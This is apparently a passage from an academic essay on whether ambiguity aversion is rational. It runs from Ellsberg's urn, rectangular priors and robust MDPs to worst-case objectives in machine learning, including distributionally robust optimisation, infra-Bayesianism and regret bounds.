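Another response, from Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, is to give up consequentialism and have agents discard whichever priors would make them abandon their plan. In the urn problem, an agent who hears that the ball is not yellow would stop considering urns with fewer than 15 black balls. The minimum probability would then be 1/3 for both red and black, so the agent would be willing to stay with black. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have planned to bet on red and kept every prior. The agent's beliefs after the same news therefore depend on a prize that the agent can no longer win.

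Siniscalchi does not think the sunk-cost example is a strong objection to this approach, because the cost only determines which plan is best, and the same pattern appears without any cost if one compares the two situations directly. He finds another example more troubling, in which the agent knows that the urn holds at most 30 black balls. If yellow pays, black is one of the best plans, and keeping to it requires the agent to discard every possibility except 30 balls of each colour, so the ambiguity disappears. But if yellow pays nothing, the agent keeps all the priors and the ambiguity remains. Ellsberg and most later writers treat ambiguity as a feature of a person's information, which is the same in both cases.

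Nevertheless, some theorists accept that choices can depend on context. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories do not show Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposes that rational agents should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity, and argues that robust choices may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

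### Rectangular sets

In 2003 the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider identified when a maxmin agent who updates every prior never has to abandon a plan. As Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain it, the condition concerns mixing parts of different priors. Take the probability of each possible piece of news from one prior P, and the probabilities of the states given that news from another prior Q:

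$$R(\omega)=P(E)\,Q(\omega\mid E)\qquad\text{for each state }\omega\text{ in the event }E$$

The set is *rectangular* if it contains every R formed in this way. The agent's set for the urn is not rectangular. Let P describe an urn with 60 yellow balls and no black ones, so that the chance of "not yellow" is 1/3. Let Q describe an urn with 60 black balls and no yellow ones, so that the chance of red given "not yellow" is also 1/3. The combined distribution gives red a probability of 1/9, which corresponds to 10 red balls, but the agent knows that there are 30.

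To make the set rectangular, the agent has to add all such combinations. The chance of yellow can then be anything from 0 to 2/3 and, separately, the chance of red given "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1.

| Bet | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $10 |
| Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $30 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $0 |

The agent now plans to choose red and still prefers red after hearing that the ball is not yellow. The plan is consistent, but the agent no longer prefers the known 2/3 chance on black or yellow, because its worst case is now an urn with only red balls. The agent also values a bet on red at $10, as though the known odds of red were uncertain.

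If the agent first learned only whether the ball was red, the original set of priors would already be rectangular, since every prior gives red the same probability. The agent's priors therefore have to depend on what the agent will learn first, even when the urn is the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not work only for convenient kinds of news. According to Siniscalchi, the approach is still the most popular in applications, even though it restricts the attitudes to ambiguity that a model can represent.

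### Why robust control makes the same assumption

A *robust Markov decision process* is a reinforcement learning problem in which the probabilities of moving between states are uncertain. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state. The robust policy can be computed backwards from the last step:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big\}$$

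The calculation takes the minimum separately for every state, action and step, so it allows any permitted distribution at one step to be combined with any permitted distribution at the next. A rectangular set must contain all these combinations. If the designer's set contains them all, the calculation gives the true worst case over the whole episode, and the policy remains optimal at every later step. Otherwise, the calculation gives the worst case over a larger set.

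In the urn problem, the first step reveals whether the ball is yellow and the second reveals whether it is red or black. Working backwards, we find that if the ball is not yellow, a bet on black is worth $0 in the worst case. At the first step, the worst case is that the ball is certainly not yellow, so the plan to choose black is worth $0 instead of $60.

This can make a controller too cautious. Suppose a drone flies to a target and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. A leg takes 10 minutes against the wind and 6 minutes with it, so the round trip takes 16 minutes in either case. A rectangular set allows a headwind on both legs, which gives 20 minutes, so a controller with an 18-minute battery would refuse to fly. Refusing is reasonable if the wind can turn between the legs. Otherwise, the designer has discarded the knowledge that the wind is steady to simplify the calculation, much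 as the ambiguity-averse agent discarded the known number of red balls to keep its plan consistent.

### Beliefs without grounds

The strongest argument on the Bayesian side is that ambiguity aversion can cause problems in staged decisions. An agent with one prior who updates by Bayes' rule never needs to refuse information or abandon a plan. But the agent has to get that prior from somewhere. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, imagine a poster for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". A Bayesian who has never heard of either must still give a probability that all cydophines are abordites. One half looks neutral, but so does assigning one quarter to each of four possible relations between the two classes. Any number would be consistent with the axioms, and they think it would be irrational to choose one arbitrarily and then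 insist on it.

Their more serious example is a government deciding whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Experts disagree about the probability, and the right decision depends on whether it is closer to 90% or 20%. If the government picked 90% merely to satisfy Savage's axioms and went to war as a result, it could hardly defend the decision. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't make beliefs reasonable, since someone who starts out certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy every axiom and never change their mind.

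Gilboa and colleagues conclude that being rational requires both consistent preferences and beliefs with some justification, and that these requirements can conflict. They compare this to the moral conflict between giving money to a beggar and treating all equally poor people alike. In such cases they ask which choice is more rational, without claiming that any choice is perfectly rational. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

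This is the best argument for the other side, but it supports doubting a single prior more directly than it supports planning for the worst case. Gilboa and colleagues mention another option, which is to keep the status quo unless there is good reason to leave it. Planning for the worst case also doesn't avoid arbitrary numbers. In another of their examples, an official deciding on a vaccine that will prevent some deaths and may cause others would still have to choose a range of probabilities.

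They also think the sure-thing principle is more compelling in some problems than in others. Applying it to the two-urn example requires an event such as "one urn gives black and the other red", which the person never observes because they draw from only one urn. In the single-urn example, the three colours are part of the problem, and anyone can check whether the ball is yellow. The objections about abandoned plans therefore use the version of Ellsberg's example in which the principle is hardest to reject.

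### Being right and not being wrong

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, use two preference relations to show how an agent can lack grounds for a choice and still make it rationally. A choice is *objectively rational* if the agent can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. The axioms give both relations the same set of priors 𝒞. An act f is objectively at least as good as g if

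$$\mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]\ge\mathbb{E}_P[u(g)]\qquad\text{for every }P\in\mathcal{C}$$

This relation leaves many pairs unranked. The subjective relation ranks every pair, by the lowest expected utility over 𝒞.

Objectively rational preferences satisfy the full independence axiom, because an argument that f is better than g extends to mixtures of each with a third act. Subjectively rational preferences need to satisfy only certainty independence, since it seems hard to convince an agent that preferring to hedge is a mistake.

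Two conditions connect the relations. *Consistency* requires the agent to follow any objective ranking. *Caution* requires the agent to take an option with known odds unless the uncertain option is objectively at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that Caution is much more demanding. Suppose the agent can either bet that a ball will be red or yellow, or take a lottery with a 40% chance of $90. The bet is worse only if the urn holds fewer than six yellow balls. Because that is possible, the agent cannot prove that the bet is at least as good, and Caution requires taking the lottery. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues later used similar conditions for misspecified models.

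Without Caution, the agent could take the worst case over any smaller set of priors inside 𝒞, including a single prior. A Bayesian who assumes 30 balls of each colour also satisfies Consistency. The account therefore explains how maxmin choices can be defensible, but it does not show that Bayesian choices are less defensible. As Gilboa and colleagues say, which axioms people find convincing is partly an empirical question.

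The two relations also help explain why the agent abandons its plan. Black is better than red if there are more than 30 black balls and worse if there are fewer, both before and after the agent hears that the ball is not yellow. The objective relation therefore does not rank them either time. The reversal comes from applying Caution twice, first to the whole urn and then to the balls that remain possible. The 2010 theorems describe preferences at one moment, so they do not settle whether the agent should apply Caution again after the news or keep to the plan that Caution recommended before it.

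## Does machine learning need a defence of ambiguity aversion?

The dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is rational concerns people who prefer known odds for their own sake. A developer can have several other reasons to minimise a worst-case loss, most of which do not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

### Whose preference is it?

In decision theory, one person holds the beliefs, makes the choice and bears the result. In machine learning, an engineer trains the model, someone else uses it, and the errors may harm a third person. Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, therefore separate the *learner*, who trains the model, from the *operator*, who uses it. In their example, an engineer trains medical software on data from European hospitals, and the doctors who use it may work elsewhere. The engineer could guess that the doctors are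 cautious and train for the worst case, but Singh and colleagues think the doctors should choose between the average and the worst case, because the choice depends on their values and their knowledge of the setting.

Their learner keeps the whole set of plausible distributions and ranks one model above another only if the first has a lower expected loss under every distribution in the set. In the weather example, suppose the frequency t of condition 3 is between 0.05 and 0.3. Predictors A and B both have a lower expected loss than C at every t, so the engineer can discard C without taking any attitude to ambiguity. A is better than B below t = 0.25 and worse above it, so the engineer leaves the choice between them to the operator. Gilboa and colleagues used the same partial ranking to define objective rationality.

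When the model class is large, the engineer can't hand the operator every remaining model. Singh and colleagues instead train for a range of objectives, using CVaR to move between the average loss across training domains and the loss on the worst ones. The operator picks a setting at deployment, but still needs a reason to pick a cautious one.

### A bound that holds whatever anyone prefers

One reason is that a worst-case value is a guarantee. Andrews and colleagues bound a model's expected loss under any distribution P by its penalised worst case V plus the penalty on P. This bound would hold even if everyone were ambiguity-neutral. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, the bounds for A and B are as follows.

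| | Bound, training frequencies | Actual loss | Bound, condition 3 in half the cases | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.70 | 2.10 | 7.21 | 5.17 |
| B | 3.93 | 2.70 | 4.44 | 4.17 |

The bounds are valid for both predictors, so a developer could deploy A and publish its bound. As Andrews and colleagues note, choosing the model with the lowest V minimises an upper bound on expected loss. But the model with the lower bound may have the higher loss. If the training frequencies are right, a developer who chooses B for its lower bound incurs an expected loss 0.6 higher per case than with A.

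The guarantee also gives the developer no basis for choosing which bound to minimise, because every λ gives a valid one. At λ = 10, B's bound is 2.78 at the training frequencies and 7.88 when condition 3 makes up half the cases. A developer who prefers the bounds for λ = 1 has chosen a looser bound near the reference in exchange for a tighter one far from it.

A developer can compute a bound without defending ambiguity aversion, but needs a further reason to choose a model by its bound. If the only reason is that the developer prefers a good guarantee to good estimated performance, the dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is rational applies to that choice.

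### Opponents and known changes

If an opponent will choose the distribution after seeing the model, the worst case is a forecast of what will happen. Suppose a rival can divert cars into fog until condition 3 makes up 30% of cases. Against this rival, the loss is 3.63 for A and 3.43 for B, so a Bayesian who knows about the rival also chooses B.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a more elaborate example. Omega, an agent that can predict its opponent's answers, has two yes-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. It asks one, and the opponent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who thinks his chance of being right is one half, expects to gain 5 cents. But if there is a question he would get wrong, Omega asks it. Bob therefore wins only if he would get both right, which happens a quarter of the time,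 and he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, who judges the bet by the worst case over the ways Omega might choose the question, declines.

A Bayesian who thought there was more than about a 10% chance that the questioner was like Omega would decline too. The essay objects that Bob would have to assume an odd causal structure, but that structure, an opponent who predicts his answers, is part of the example. The example shows the danger of ignoring an opponent, but gives no special reason for caution when there isn't one.

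In many real settings, only some of the uncertainty comes from an opponent. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) describes an AI system that manages investments. Some traders learn from its behaviour and try to profit at its expense, while other price movements come from political events or technological breakthroughs. The case for planning against an opponent applies to the traders but not to the breakthroughs.

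A developer does not need to minimise worst-case loss when the change in conditions is known, either. If they know that t will rise to 0.3, they can minimise expected loss at 0.3. If half the days will have t = 0.05 and half t = 0.3, A's loss is 0.3 lower than B's on average, although B is better on the foggier days. A developer who chooses B needs some reason to care especially about the worst days.

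### Penalties that lower the held-out loss

Many developers use a robust objective because it makes a model predict better on new data from the same source. Kuhn and colleagues note that popular regularisers have a robust interpretation, and think this partly explains why regularisation works well in practice. A developer who keeps a regulariser because it lowers held-out loss is trying to reduce ordinary average loss, and so does not need to defend ambiguity aversion.

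But this reason doesn't support pessimism as such. Kuhn and colleagues also discuss *optimistic* objectives, which take the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. These recover many estimators from robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers. They also lead to the upper confidence bound algorithms that reinforcement learning agents use to choose which options to explore. If some training labels are wrong, an optimistic objective may produce the better model by giving high-loss examples less weight. A developer who judges by held-out loss should use whichever objective does better.

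### Duties and standards

A regulator might require that the camera's expected loss stay below a limit κ for every fog frequency up to 30%. If κ is 3.5, B passes and A fails. If κ is 3.7, both pass, and the developer can choose A for its lower average loss. The developer's problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\ell(\theta,Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta,Z)]\le\kappa$$

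An ambiguity-neutral developer would solve this problem to obey the rule. The developer needs to minimise the worst case outright only if the limit is so strict that no other model can pass. Under any looser limit, doing so gives up average performance unnecessarily.

The regulator has to justify the limit and the range of frequencies, and may do so with the moral and political argument that the people exposed to errors never agreed to the risk. A duty to protect the worst-off group also rests on a moral and political argument, and the developer then takes on the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi instead of the one between Ellsberg and Savage.

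### When every model is wrong

Another motive is misspecification, which can make Bayesian learning fail badly. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias and gives every bias equal probability. The coin actually lands in runs of 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, each run twice as long as the last. After the fifth run the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next 32 flips are all tails. The agent makes the same error at every later run.

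Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework in which each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero. A hypothesis can specify this and leave the other bits completely open. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages the results using its prior over hypotheses.

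In the weather example, suppose the agent gives probability 0.8 to the hypothesis that t lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that t lies between 0.05 and 0.6. The averaged worst cases are then 3.17 for A and 3.21 for B, so the agent chooses A. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, they are 3.52 and 3.38, and it chooses B. This rule, like Bayesian DRO, is maxmin over a set of mixtures, and the prior limits its pessimism. Diffractor and Vanessa present the worst case as a guarantee in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, since the agent does better than its guaranteed utility when nobody is playing against it.

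Appel and Kosoy prove learning guarantees for this approach. Each model M gives, for every action a, a set M(a) of distributions over what the agent will observe. The model is true if the actual distribution always lies in that set, even if it changes over time or reacts to the agent. Let f<sup>M</sup>(a) be the lowest expected reward for action a over M(a). Over T rounds, the regret is

$$\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big\{T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big\}$$

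Here θ is the environment and r<sub>t</sub> is the reward in round t. The baseline is the best guaranteed reward under M, whereas minimax regret uses the best achievable result under each distribution.

For example, suppose a model gives one action a sure reward of 0.5 and another an expected reward somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that always takes the sure reward has no regret under this model, even if the other action always pays 0.9. But if the class also contains a true model in which the second action pays at least 0.8, an agent with low regret on every model must eventually earn at least about 0.8 per round. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the most informative true model in the class.

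For reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret after T episodes grows at most as H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as T<sup>2/3</sup>. The algorithm that achieves the √T rate is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether an efficient one can match it. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower regret bounds for a related problem.

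These guarantees hold whatever the agent prefers, but they concern guaranteed reward, and a critic can still ask why an agent should aim for that. Appel and Kosoy give a practical reason. Adversarial problems usually take the best action in hindsight as the baseline, but in some robust problems regret against that baseline must grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

Updating brings back the problem of abandoned plans. Kosoy explains in the interview that the framework avoids it by also storing the value the agent would have received had events gone differently. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, an agent that hears the ball is not yellow still counts what its plan would have won on yellow. Black therefore keeps its worst-case value of $60 against $30 for red, and the agent stays with black. This means that a prize the agent can no longer win affects its choice, which is what critics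 disliked in Hanany and Klibanoff's proposal.

### Why not use a prior over shifts?

A Bayesian can reply that a good prior can justify the same caution as a set. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that t stays at 0.1 and a 30% chance that the car will go to a region where t is 0.65. The expected value of t is 0.265, which is above 0.25, so the developer chooses B without any aversion to ambiguity. Some of the caution in robust training may just reflect a belief that conditions will change.

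Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, asked Kosoy the general question of why an agent should not use a mixture of all the distributions in the convex set. She answered that any mixture an agent can compute makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. The agent is then certain that the world is no more complex than its own calculations, which is false.

In the comments on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a reader questioned whether this matters. Suppose a learner must determine whether an unknown function returns the size of a graph's largest fully connected group of points or of its largest group with no connections. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about a single graph in which every pair of points is connected. Someone replied that such cases are contrived, and that no class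 of hypotheses that people can write down and a machine can learn will contain an exact description of the universe. This is plausible, but even if the prior omits the truth, it doesn't follow that using the worst case over a set is the best response.

When data shift between training and deployment, the more ordinary difficulty is lack of evidence. Singh and colleagues stress that collecting more data cannot remove uncertainty about where people will use a model. If only one frequency is unknown, the Bayesian and robust approaches require about the same amount of judgement, because the Bayesian must choose an average t and the robust developer an upper limit. For images with thousands of pixels, a few limits can define the set of changes to guard against, but a prior has to spread probability over every possible change. The robust approach is only more convenient here, and its limits can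 be as arbitrary as a prior.

Singh and colleagues also report Walley's objection that a probability distribution over distributions collapses to a single distribution if it guides behaviour coherently. They conclude that assuming such a prior amounts to assuming that training and deployment data come from one distribution. The collapse does occur for a fixed predictor, because its expected loss depends only on the average t. A model that can adapt is different, because 20 cases from the new region would usually reveal whether t is 0.1 or 0.65, and the model can use a prior over these two values to learn from those cases.

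### Imprecise probability as a foundation

In *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision*, Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) give a more basic reason for using sets, which is that some data have no single distribution to estimate. They study sequences in which each case comes from its own distribution within a set. The overall frequency of an event may then never settle. In the doubling coin sequence, for instance, the share of heads keeps moving between about 1/3 and 2/3, so an interval describes it better than any one number. The overall frequency may also settle while the frequency in some subpopulation differs from it.

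They argue that a person facing such data is justified in holding imprecise beliefs, which would resolve part of a dispute among philosophers about whether it is ever rational to hold them. They add that the argument does not settle the case DRO is usually taken to describe, in which one precise distribution generates the data and the set represents ignorance of it.

A set of probabilities also has to be judged as a forecast. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguish two similar-looking uses of the worst case. The first is in making decisions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% to 30% chance of rain, carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 3.5. A person who plans for 30% takes the umbrella, since the expected cost of going without is 1.05, while someone who plans for 25% leaves it at home. The probability each person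 plans for reflects their attitude to ambiguity. The second use is in summarising performance. A forecaster who serves several regions may judge the forecasts by the region where they lead to the highest average cost. Worst-group training uses the same criterion as its objective.

Only the first use needs a defence of ambiguity aversion; the second needs a reason to judge by the worst region, such as a duty or a standard. Fröhlich and Williamson assume both, partly because the two fit together well mathematically. They also find that the forecast with the best worst-case score need not be *calibrated*, meaning roughly that its stated uncertainty need not match what happens. For precise forecasts, the two goals coincide.

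In their programme, the use of sets of probabilities does not depend on anyone disliking unknown odds. A forecaster who doesn't know the user's loss function may need to report a set, because the best single forecast changes with the loss, as it did for log loss and the Brier score. But making a decision from that set still requires a rule, and optimising for the worst case is only one such rule.

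### Caution for its own sake

The remaining case is a developer who has no opponent, standard or duty in mind and simply prefers models whose performance is less ambiguous. Kuhn and colleagues support the worst-case criterion with evidence that this preference is widespread. One study they cite found that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, is more active when people face unknown odds, and another found the preference in rhesus macaques. These findings help explain such choices but do not justify them. A developer who relies on this preference has to answer the objections that ambiguity aversion can lead people to refuse free information and abandon their plans.

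Sometimes the cautious person is the user. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) is about whether AI systems that act for people should adopt their users' attitudes to risk or have attitudes set in some other way. An adviser can respect a client's caution without sharing it, so a developer might build a cautious system for a cautious user without claiming that the caution is rational. But if the user's preferences would lead them to pay to avoid free information, a system that copies those preferences would pay too.

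The table lists the six justifications with what each one assumes.

| Justification | Assumption needed | Dispute over ambiguity aversion inherited? |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee | The penalty or set covers the distributions that matter | Not for the bound; yes for choosing by it without a further reason |
| A real opponent or a known change | The opponent wants high loss and can reach the whole set; a known change needs only the new frequencies | No |
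| Lower held-out loss | Future data resemble the held-out data | No |
| A duty or a standard | A moral or legal reason for the limit or priority | No, but a moral dispute replaces it |
| Every model is wrong | Some set in the class contains the truth, and guaranteed reward is the right aim | Partly, in the step from a set to its worst case |
| Caution for its own sake | The preference survives reflection | Yes, in full |
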